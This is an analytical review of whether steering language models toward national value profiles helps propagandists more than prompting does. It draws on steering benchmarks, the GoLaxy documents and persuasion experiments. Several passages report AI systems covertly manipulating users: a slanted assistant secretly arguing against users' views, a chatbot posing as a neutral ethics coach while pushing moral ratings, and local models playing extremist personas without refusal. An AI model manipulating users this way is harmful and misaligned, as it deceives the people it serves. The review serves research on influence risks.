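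Schroeder and colleagues, 22 researchers writing in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate toward shared goals, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could "tailor messages to the beliefs and cultural cues of each community". It could also run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions, or make it seem that many independent people agree.

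In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say this illustrates the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits inherent to human-operated systems", which AI could remove. They call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms reward and moderate content, so their proposed remedies start with detection on the platforms.

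Olejnik is more concerned about very small actors, and tested whether they have the means. Four small models that run on a personal computer each played eight political characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic man or woman of the far right. They produced 11,520 replies to 180 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, either responding directly or arguing with another user's comment. One of the four models, Qwen3, also scored how well each reply fitted its character. The typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and no model refused any request. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' direct replies counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% when they argued with another user.

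Olejnik concludes from this that individuals can now operate "capabilities that once required well-resourced teams". In *AI Propaganda Factories*, a shorter article for general readers, Olejnik (2025) adds that the tests ran on a powerful laptop, where no company could observe or stop them. The experiment shows that a lone operator can produce replies in character, but it didn't test whether the replies persuade anyone, since no human read them as part of it.

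The GoLaxy documents matter because they concern a real firm. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how, in 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Josh Goldstein who led the 2023 forecast) a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal papers. He and the political scientist Brett Benson made the find public in a New York Times essay, reprinted as The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They write that GoLaxy builds psychological profiles from social media, fits content to a person's "values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities", and can then use AI personas to engage the person in conversation. According to the documents, the firm picked out thousands of participants and opinion leaders from 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong, and profiled more than 5,000 Taiwanese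 people's accounts.

GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals. Axios couldn't verify the documents in August 2025, but the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released them publicly the next month. The documents contain no sample conversations. Ohlberg, who treats GoLaxy as typical of its industry, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the firm wants to do, but much weaker evidence that its methods work.

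They also suggest that a national profile would be too coarse for such a firm, which wants to know about particular people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's personal steering comes closer, but it starts from a 57-item questionnaire, which a propagandist's targets won't fill in. The firm would have to guess their values from their posts, and errors in those guesses would carry over into the steering.

None of these sources tested steering. The most direct warning about it comes from Dang and colleagues, who build steering vectors. They call activation steering "dual-use" because it can move a model away from a population's values as well as toward them, or "amplify minority viewpoints into the dominant output". They released their vectors and scenarios for research use only and advise against deployment without human oversight.

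### Why others doubt that steering adds much

The sceptical argument begins with the point that some governments already have enough people to write propaganda. According to Ohlberg, the Communist Youth League alone organises a network of 20 million part-time volunteers who comment online. Goldstein and colleagues themselves list reaching the target and avoiding detection among the main limits on a campaign. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke, an executive at an AI company, argues that the choice of audience and timing matters as much as the content.

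Foreign-language writing is an exception, since skilled staff are scarce. But an ordinary language model already writes fluently in many languages, so this gain doesn't come from steering.

Even well-placed messages may achieve little, because people's opinions are hard to change. Sceptics disagree with Schroeder and colleagues about why people ignored the 2016 Russian operation. If the posts were too slow and clumsy, AI removes that obstacle, but producing more of them will help little if strangers' posts rarely change political opinions. The 2016 result fits both explanations, and the question is still open ten years later. DiResta (2026), one of the researchers behind the 2023 forecast, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but not that these campaigns have been shown to influence public opinion.

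Finally, a prompt may already be enough. Olejnik's experiment is the sceptic's best evidence for this, though it is usually treated as a reason for alarm. The characters were short lists of traits pasted into a prompt, with no steering, and the choice of model made little difference. Scores were already above 4 on a five-point scale, so a more elaborate method could have raised them by less than one point.

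That last argument is weaker for cultural profiles, because Olejnik tested familiar political types, and only in English. Models may stay in character less reliably as a Nigerian farmer or a Vietnamese pensioner, whose values are further from the models' defaults, and these are the cases researchers develop steering for.

The first two arguments are also weak when applied to a deployer of chatbots. It already has an audience, and its users have asked for advice, unlike people scrolling past a stranger's post. Here the sceptic has to rely on the third argument and extend it to fine-tuning, since a company that controls its own model can slant it without any of the new methods. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for covert campaigns that lack reach, and weaker for slanted assistants.

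### Naming a harm without an actor, a route and a comparison

Much of the disagreement persists because both sides discuss harms in the abstract. The claim that steering could enable cultural manipulation is hard to deny but impossible to test. The warning by Dang and colleagues has the same weakness. A written prompt can also push a model away from a population's values, so an assessor can't tell from the warning what the new method adds.

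A testable version would be that a commercial firm writing for Vietnamese readers persuades more of them with a steering vector and a good prompt than with the prompt alone. If an experiment supported this, the assessor would still have to ask whether fine-tuning the same model would have worked equally well, and whether the firm has accounts that Vietnamese readers follow.

How much steering adds over other methods depends on who uses it. A lone operator who uses only a commercial chatbot can't steer its activations, so a steering vector adds nothing unless they switch to an open-weight model, which may write worse. A government that runs its own assistant can use every method, so the comparison that matters is whether steering hides a slant better than fine-tuning does. No one can check the claim that "propagandists can already do this with a prompt" without knowing who the propagandists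 are and what they want to produce. It may be true of the lone operator's English posts but false of the government's assistant.

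## How much control steering adds over a written prompt

Steering adds control only where it does better than a well-written prompt. Three research teams have tested both on the same models. Steering added little in most of their tests and a great deal in one, partly because the teams asked the models very different questions.

### Crash dilemmas in 20 countries

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA, their persona-panel method, on dilemmas that each vary one attribute of the possible victims, such as their age, their sex or how many there are. Six attributes give six rates per country, for example how often the model spares the younger group. The human rates come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million such decisions from around the world. With rates written as numbers from 0 to 1, the score is

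distance = √(sum of the six squared differences between the model's rates and people's rates)

This distance fell by 10% to 24% for six of the seven open-weight models tested and by 3% for the smallest. It fell by 21% for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, but the pattern of that model's six rates was still unrelated to the human pattern.

Those percentages compare DISCA with no steering. Dao-Sy and colleagues also tested several alternatives on one model, Phi-4. The last column below converts each distance into the error per attribute if all six errors were the same size.

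| Method on Phi-4 | Distance | Equivalent error per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | .454 | 18.5 points |
| One written country profile | .452 | 18.5 points |
| Activation steering | .430 | 17.6 points |
| Random noise, the same for every country | .403 | 16.5 points |
| Six prompted personas, averaged | .364 | 14.9 points |
| DISCA | .346 | 14.1 points |

DISCA's advantage over a written prompt depends on how the prompt is written. The single written profile produced no improvement, but the six-persona prompt, which uses no survey statistics, achieved 83% of DISCA's improvement when the persona descriptions were long. With one-sentence descriptions, its distance was .460, slightly worse than no steering. Lengthening the descriptions therefore made about five times as much difference as switching from the six personas to DISCA.

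The noise result is odder because the method contains no information about any country, yet it still beat activation steering. It randomly switches off parts of the model and averages eight runs. The activation steering used a single layer and one fixed strength, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful search might improve it. The noise probably helped by making the model less certain. If people spare the younger group 65% of the time and the model does so 95% of the time, anything that makes the model less certain brings it closer to them and improves its score.

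Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the effect of just lowering the model's confidence by dividing the unsteered model's score gaps by 8. This beat DISCA on four of the seven models, although they chose the number based on the human answers, which DISCA has no access to. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from lower confidence alone, which is of no use to a propagandist.

They also gave the panel the wrong country's profile. On a model with 7 billion weights, a random country's profile worsened the distance by .001 and the most dissimilar country's by .003. On one with 14 billion, both worsened it by about .02. The right profile did better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. In a further check, the steered answers for a country were no closer to that country's human preferences than to a random country's. Most of the improvement seems to be a general move toward how people answer such dilemmas,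 with little that is specific to Vietnam or Brazil. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to reach Vietnamese readers in particular.

### Tests where naming the country is enough

DISCA's results against prompts were little better on other tasks. In one, models wrote short passages about everyday topics, and Dao-Sy and colleagues counted mentions of things typical of the target country. When the prompt left out the country's name, the count over 288 prompts rose from 8 without steering to 47 with DISCA. A plain average over the same personas reached 49, so DISCA's extra steps didn't increase the count. When the prompt named the country, the count fell from 245 without steering to 189 with it.

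The second comparison is the relevant one, because anyone writing propaganda for Vietnam would name Vietnam in the prompt. It still gives some evidence that steering helps. A language model acting as a judge preferred the steered passage for cultural fit in 88 of the 130 pairs where the prompt named the country and the judge made a choice. Counting culturally typical things may miss some of what makes a text fit a culture.

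One written profile and DISCA performed almost equally on a test of social norms in 17 countries. The profile raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.4%, and DISCA raised it to 57.6%. On questions from the Arab Opinion Index, a prompt that only named the country came closer to people's answers than DISCA, which did no better on that measure than the unsteered model. Half of the 14 countries in that test had no World Values Survey data, so DISCA used a regional profile for them.

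### Positions on the cultural map

The best evidence that steering adds control comes from Dang and colleagues, who measured how far three small models, of 3 to 4 billion weights, ended up from the surveyed positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. These are the average distances over the four countries, in map units:

| Model | Unsteered | Written profile | Profile and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
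| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adding the general vector to the profile made a very large difference for Qwen and brought a modest gain for Llama. The results for Gemma were uneven, since the profile alone came closer to Denmark and Vietnam than the profile and vector together.

The comparison also favours the vector because Dang and colleagues tuned its strength to each country but did not tune the prompt. The prompt's profiles also contained the doubtful claims that Danes and Mexicans are unhappy. Wedgwood and colleagues found that wording alone changes how closely a model matches a survey, so rewriting the prompt a few times might have narrowed the gap.

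#### Why the written profile worked here

A written profile moved Gemma more than a third of the way to its targets, while a similar paragraph did not move Phi-4. The difference is probably due largely to the test questions. The profiles used by Dang and colleagues give a country's typical answers to ten survey questions, and their dilemmas cover the same ten topics, so the prompt contains something close to the answers. The paragraph in the DISCA test describes religion, trust and national pride, and the model then has to decide whom a car should hit. It isn't obvious what a person's trust in strangers implies about that decision, and Dao-Sy and colleagues don't claim that it implies anything.

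The effect of a written profile also depends on the model. Even with near-answers in the prompt, the profile produced a statistically clear improvement in only five of the twelve combinations of model and country, and four of those five used Gemma. Phi-4 may respond weakly to profiles.

A propagandist knows the topic in advance and can write a profile about it. If the campaign concerns a trade agreement, the prompt can describe what people in the country think about jobs, prices and foreign companies. The profile's near-zero effect on crash dilemmas is therefore a poor guide to what a prompt could do for a campaign.

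#### Moving one axis drags the other

Steering along one axis of the map also moves a model along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this as

entanglement ratio = movement on the other axis ÷ movement on the intended axis

A ratio of 0 would mean that moving a model along one axis did not move it along the other. With vectors alone, the three models' average ratios ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, so pushing a model one unit toward secular values also moved it about three quarters of a unit along the axis from survival to self-expression. Adding the written profile lowered the range to 0.53 to 0.74.

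Some of this entanglement reflects the world, because the two axes also have a correlation of 0.47 across real countries. It still limits anyone who wants an unusual combination, such as a persona who is devout and often signs petitions. A user can at least specify both traits in a prompt, though Dang and colleagues found some entanglement with prompts as well.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports tests of 50 behaviours in which increasing the steering strength made a trait show more strongly up to a point, after which the trait faded.

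Steering also made the models slightly worse at answering general-knowledge questions. On a set of 1,000, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.0% with a profile and a country-specific vector. The profile alone had already lowered it to 56.2%, so the vector accounts for less than half of the loss. Qwen lost three percentage points and Llama about two with the same combination.

### Values or answer habits

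A steered model may pick option B more often because its expressed values have shifted, or just because steering made the letter B more likely. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Then they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

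The vectors mostly pushed toward the original answer letters rather than the original meanings. Under five new assignments of letters to answers, the push toward the original letter ranged from 3.0 to 4.1 on the study's scale, while the push toward the original meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. A component with about 15% of each vector's squared length accounted for 96% of the effect on the letters. On a second set of questions about social norms, however, the vectors pushed toward the meaning instead.

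A preference for the letter B probably doesn't explain the results on the cultural map. Dang and colleagues built their vectors from the wording of the options and shuffled the letters in their tests, which would largely cancel it out. But they still have to show that choices in the dilemmas express the survey values. They asked 65 Vietnamese people to answer both the ten survey questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were clearly related for six of the ten values, though for trust the relationship ran in the wrong direction. They found no clear relationship for happiness, petitions, national pride, or the choice between security and self-expression. A model that reaches Vietnam's position on the map has therefore matched a measure that is only partly related to Vietnamese people's survey answers.

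Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice results with free text, and free text matters more for propaganda. A published vector for refusing requests produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions and no detectable change in written responses. A vector for sycophancy did the reverse. Multiple-choice results alone therefore don't show whether a steered model's articles will change in the same way, or at all.

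Poole and Jahanbakhsh did score free text, though for individual Americans rather than countries. They used a model to rate which values each piece of advice expressed, then correlated the ratings with the person's own priorities. The average correlation was .13 without personalisation, .34 with vectors alone and .37 with a prompt naming the relevant values. Combining the prompt with vectors gave .48, and combining it with fine-tuning gave .52. Adding vectors to a good prompt therefore helped, though slightly less than adding fine-tuning, and vectors alone were no better than the prompt alone.

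The better match came with weaker arguments. A second rating model scored the logic of the advice at 4.0 out of 5 without personalisation, 3.8 with the prompt and 3.2 with the prompt and vectors. Its scores may be too low, since it rated the fine-tuned model's advice well below how human readers rated it.

Readers may barely notice the change in values. When 51 people rated the prompted advice, they found the targeted values only 0.19 points stronger, on a 1-to-6 scale, than in ordinary advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't ask people to rate the values in steered advice, so it is unknown how noticeable the vectors' added effect would be.

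All these vectors ran on small open-weight models, whereas a propagandist could prompt a much stronger commercial one. In the closest available comparison, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached .35, below the steered model's .48. Flash-Lite was a cheap model even when Google released it, so this result is weak evidence of how well prompting would work on the best models of late 2026.

### How faithful a simulated audience is

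A model used to test messages has to answer as the target population would, and older models made systematic errors when asked to do this. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of people's moral concerns in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people, and found that the estimates were better for Western societies than for others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models, which included GPT-4o and earlier OpenAI systems, overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and asking in local languages didn't remove the bias.

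An operator who relied on such a model might drop an appeal to purity that would have worked in Morocco, because purity was among the values the models underestimated most consistently. The errors are largest in the countries a foreign operator is likely to know least about. Current models may do better, and a persona built from survey data at least starts from the right averages.

Personas tend to exaggerate, which is a different error. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Dao-Sy and colleagues, found that political personas exaggerated the most and that some personas completely reversed a model's preference. A simulated conservative might therefore reject a message that real conservatives would only mildly dislike.

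Averaging several personas reduces the exaggeration but can leave too little disagreement among them to show which message would win over a minority of the audience. DISCA's four personas all chose the same side in about nine dilemmas out of ten.

A test on 560 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center comes closer to what an operator needs, because it compares the whole spread of answers in 15 countries. A score of 0 means an identical spread and 1 means no overlap. A 7-billion-weight model scored .61 unsteered, .59 with a written profile, .58 with DISCA and .57 with a plain average of the personas. Steering therefore improved on the written profile by only .01 to .02, and every version remained far from the real distribution. The test also doesn't show whether a simulated audience would rank messages correctly.

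### Why a survey match is not a measure of propaganda

No published experiment appears to have tested whether text from a value-steered model persuades readers better than text from a well-prompted one. The nearest studies did not measure whether readers were persuaded. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the tone and quality of steered text, and they noticed the intended emotions. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) found that steering changed how often AI agents expressed thanks, apologised and made indirect requests when negotiating with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice fitted to a person's values is likely to persuade that person more, but they did not test this.

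Without such an experiment, we can't assume that a better survey match means better propaganda, and in one respect the two conflict. A model that matches a population perfectly gives the answers its people already give. If most of them oppose a trade agreement, the model opposes it too, but a propagandist promoting the agreement needs a text that argues for it. That text has to start from the readers' values and lead them to a conclusion they don't yet hold, and none of the scores in these tests measures a model's ability to do that.

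## Whether messages matched to people's values persuade more

Value matching means arguing for a position in terms of the values the audience already holds. Experiments compare a matched message with another message, which is easy to outperform if it clashes with the reader's values. To judge uplift, an assessor needs a comparison with the best ordinary message.

### Choosing an advertisement for each voter

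Campaigns were tailoring advertisements to voters long before chatbots existed. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how much American campaigns could gain from this, in experiments summarised in MIT News' *Study*. In the first phase, most of the more than 23,000 participants watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). A control group received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used machine learning to identify from the results which advertisements worked best on which kinds of people.

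In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants received the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them. Picking each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. For example, if the best single advertisement moved opinion by a hypothetical 2 percentage points, picking by one trait would move it by 3.4. Using several traits, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further gain.

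The advantage of targeting also varied between issues. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that random and best-performing advertisements also moved opinion on basic income, but only the targeted ones clearly moved opinion on immigration.

This is the best evidence that targeting works, but it relied on thousands of people's reactions to finished advertisements. A cultural value profile describes what people care about, but someone using it alone would still have to guess how they will react to a message. The profile would add little if those reactions were already known.

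Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used the same approach with five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 US election. Compared with choosing ads at random, targeting had no average effect on partisans, but it shifted opinion by 7 to 9 points among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted. A result for such a narrow group is more likely to be due to chance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

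### Arguing in the audience's moral terms

Moral reframing means arguing for the same position with different moral reasons. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. For example, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* includes two short texts that argue for using AI in healthcare. One promises more equal access to good care, while the other appeals to tradition and purity and calls keeping Americans healthy a patriotic duty.

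Early studies suggested that matching messages to people's values makes them more persuasive. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* summarises this research, including work by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. Liberals moved toward a conservative policy when the argument for it rested on liberal values, but not when it rested on conservative ones. Conservatives likewise moved toward liberal policies when the argument rested on conservative values, but not when it rested on liberal ones. However, these comparisons were only with arguments from values the audience didn't share. They show that avoiding such arguments helps, but not whether matching adds anything beyond that, which a propagandist would need to know.

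Later results are less consistent. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, one-sentence reframings moved liberals toward liberal positions regardless of which values the sentence invoked. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, appeals to care and fairness made some people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but did not change people's concern about refugee numbers, their views on refugee policy, or what they did for refugees. Texts about AI that emphasised different moral values shifted liberals' support for the technology but not conservatives'.

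Language models might still make reframing more common. Few people reframe an argument on their own initiative, even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive, according to experiments by Feinberg and Willer cited in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026). A model will do it whenever a prompt asks, so this isn't a reason to expect much from steering.

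### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. Reviews of message matching usually report a correlation, r, between receiving a matched message and being persuaded. When the groups are of equal size, it converts to a difference between them as follows:

difference in standard deviations = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

*Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) covers the widest range of experiments, with messages matched to people's motives, values and similar traits. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* covers messages adapted to an ethnic group's culture, which is closer to the subject of national profiles. *Does tailoring matter?* covers printed health advice and measures what people did afterwards.

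| Review | Evidence | Average r | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | 702 tests | .20 | 0.41 |
| *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* | 58 comparisons, 30,006 people | .12 | 0.24 |
| *Does tailoring matter?* | 57 studies, 58,454 people | .074 | 0.15 |

The first figure is implausibly large as a gain over a good political message. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot openly argue with people about basic income, the entire conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and matching alone is unlikely to add more than that. The figure is more likely due to the choice of comparison message, because Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues find the largest gains when matched messages are compared with messages that conflict with the audience's motives.

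The cancer review gives the most direct support for using cultural values. Messages that drew on a group's values, norms and religious beliefs persuaded significantly more than those that adapted only surface features, such as language and diet. But people have their own reasons to want health advice, unlike a political message from a stranger. *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), a review of 25 years of experiments, suggests that the benefit is uncertain even in ordinary advertising.

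### Tailored messages written by a language model

Language models make it cheap to write a separate message for every reader, and some experiments suggest that readers prefer these tailored messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed untailored ones.

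Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty. They first showed 10 real political advertisements from Facebook to 440 people in Britain and then to another 804. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive the closer its style was to their own level of openness. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's versions.

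With ChatGPT's versions, ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 0.03 points lower for each standard deviation of mismatch. The data were reasonably compatible with a decrease of 0.02 to 0.04 points (the 95% confidence interval). With GPT-3's versions, the effect was smaller and might have been due to chance.

Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in 100,000. They count people as persuaded if their rating of an advertisement would rise above the middle of the scale. Participants didn't report their opinions on the issue before and after seeing the advertisements. They also saw only versions written for people high or low in openness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a matched version works better than a good neutral one.

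Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared targeted with non-targeted advertisements. Their three studies relied on participants' ratings of persuasiveness, which were higher for the targeted advertisements with or without a warning.

#### When the generic message does as well

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether messages tailored to their readers change opinions more than other messages do. They had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to up to nine of their own demographic and political traits. Others read one tailored to traits they did not have, or a generic message written without any personal data. The table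 shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones. The reported significance test implies a confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.9 for the gain from tailoring, so tailoring may help slightly but is unlikely to add more than one point. Adding more traits made no clear difference. Readers of the tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written them, which would be a drawback in a covert campaign.

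Tailoring would have looked better if Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the generic message. Correctly tailored messages were 1.7 points ahead of wrongly tailored ones, though this difference might be due to chance. Wrongly tailored messages were only half as effective as generic ones, a statistically clear difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument on an issue may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what particular groups believe, or may reduce them to a stereotype that puts readers off. Steering toward survey data might correct GPT-4's mistakes about a group, but it can't help if the best argument is the same for everyone, and using a national average could easily produce stereotypes too.

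*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear difference from tailoring. GPT-4 argued about immigration with 1,862 Americans and about teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Generic messages, tailored messages and two kinds of six-turn conversation each moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between these approaches, but they could have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring.

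Tests of consumer advertisements compare language models with human writers more often than they compare tailored messages with generic ones. Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people choose between advertisements by a language model and by human experts, all tailored to the reader's personality. The model's advertisements won 51.1% of the choices, a result that chance could explain. In a second test, with 800 people and general appeals, such as to authority or to what most people do, the model's share rose to 59.1%. The second test shows that a model can write a strong advertisement without knowing anything about the reader. It doesn't show that general appeals beat tailored ones, because it also used images and different principles.

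### Tailoring in conversation

In a conversation, a chatbot can respond to a person's actual objections, which ought to make personal data more useful. The most widely cited evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, it raised the odds of agreement by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance of agreement would rise to 64%.

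*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this 81% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Meguellati and colleagues, however, describe the comparison as one between GPT-4 and a human. If so, the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, report that GPT-4 without the data was not significantly more persuasive than the human debaters. This suggests that the data helped but doesn't show by how much, so 81% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of personalisation.

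Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide a much more precise estimate. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. These are the gains in percentage points, with confidence intervals where available:

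| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion-predicting model, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
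| Personalisation | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Personalisation helped only a little, with no version adding more than 1 point. The model received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and some versions also used nine facts such as age and party. A person's own explanation probably reveals more about the values behind their opinion than a national average could, so a country profile would have to be surprisingly useful to add even 0.43 points.

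Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing as one of eight instructions. It did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best instruction was to give facts and evidence, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing may have done worse because it left less room for facts. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and the researchers did not need value profiles to produce this effect.

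The persuasion-predicting model resembles the simulated audience a propagandist might build by steering. At each turn, it compared at least 12 candidate replies and chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. But it was trained on 56,283 conversations with real people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Data on how people react is again more useful than a profile of their values. Even this method added only 0.6 points on average with models that companies had already trained heavily.

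#### Newer models without tailoring

The models now persuade well with very simple instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading chatbots with real campaign videos in August 2025. One argument was for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a video raised it by 13.5, with standard errors of about 1 point. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier experiment.

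These comparisons favour the chatbots, because the videos lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation. Still, half of the participants in the chatbot groups talked to a model that had no special instructions on how to persuade. Instructions to use facts brought no overall gain this time. They lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models improved slightly. The best instructions therefore depend on the model, so the 2025 ranking of methods may not hold for the models of late 2026.

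A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and none needed a profile of the participant's values. A propagandist's choice of model could matter more than tailoring messages to people's values.

### Assistants that inform and assistants that argue

A slanted assistant might just answer questions in a way that reflects its values, without arguing for anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,523 Americans that tested whether this is enough to change people's views.

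The researchers first asked 43 models about political issues to find out which way each leaned. Participants then considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and discussed most of them with a model for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants a model that leaned conservative or liberal, instructed either to argue for that side or just to stay on topic. In two further conditions, participants talked to a balanced model or to no model. They then said whether they supported the proposal.

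Models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. Telling the same models to argue for a side moved people 10.6 points further toward it. Aldahoul and colleagues call this "steering", but they changed only the instructions in the prompt, not activations or scores.

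This result is reassuring about mild, unintended leanings, but people may have resisted the slant or it may hardly have appeared. Conversations with the instructed models ended on the model's side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the uninstructed ones. One would expect this if the leanings measured with survey questions mostly disappeared in a short, factual conversation. An assistant steered strongly enough to change its free text could influence people more than these models did.

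An instructed assistant doesn't have to look partisan either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach but directed it to push the user's rating of an immoral act in a chosen direction within five minutes, without telling the user.

#### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In daily use, persuasion also depends on the topic coming up. Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search and voice features, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. During those eight weeks, the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. A second group kept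 the ordinary assistant. A third group also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) with the covert assistant and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) with the open conversation.

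Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had had a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, the figure was 60%. If the whole effect fell on these people, it would be about

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations each

This is still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. A passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained argument.

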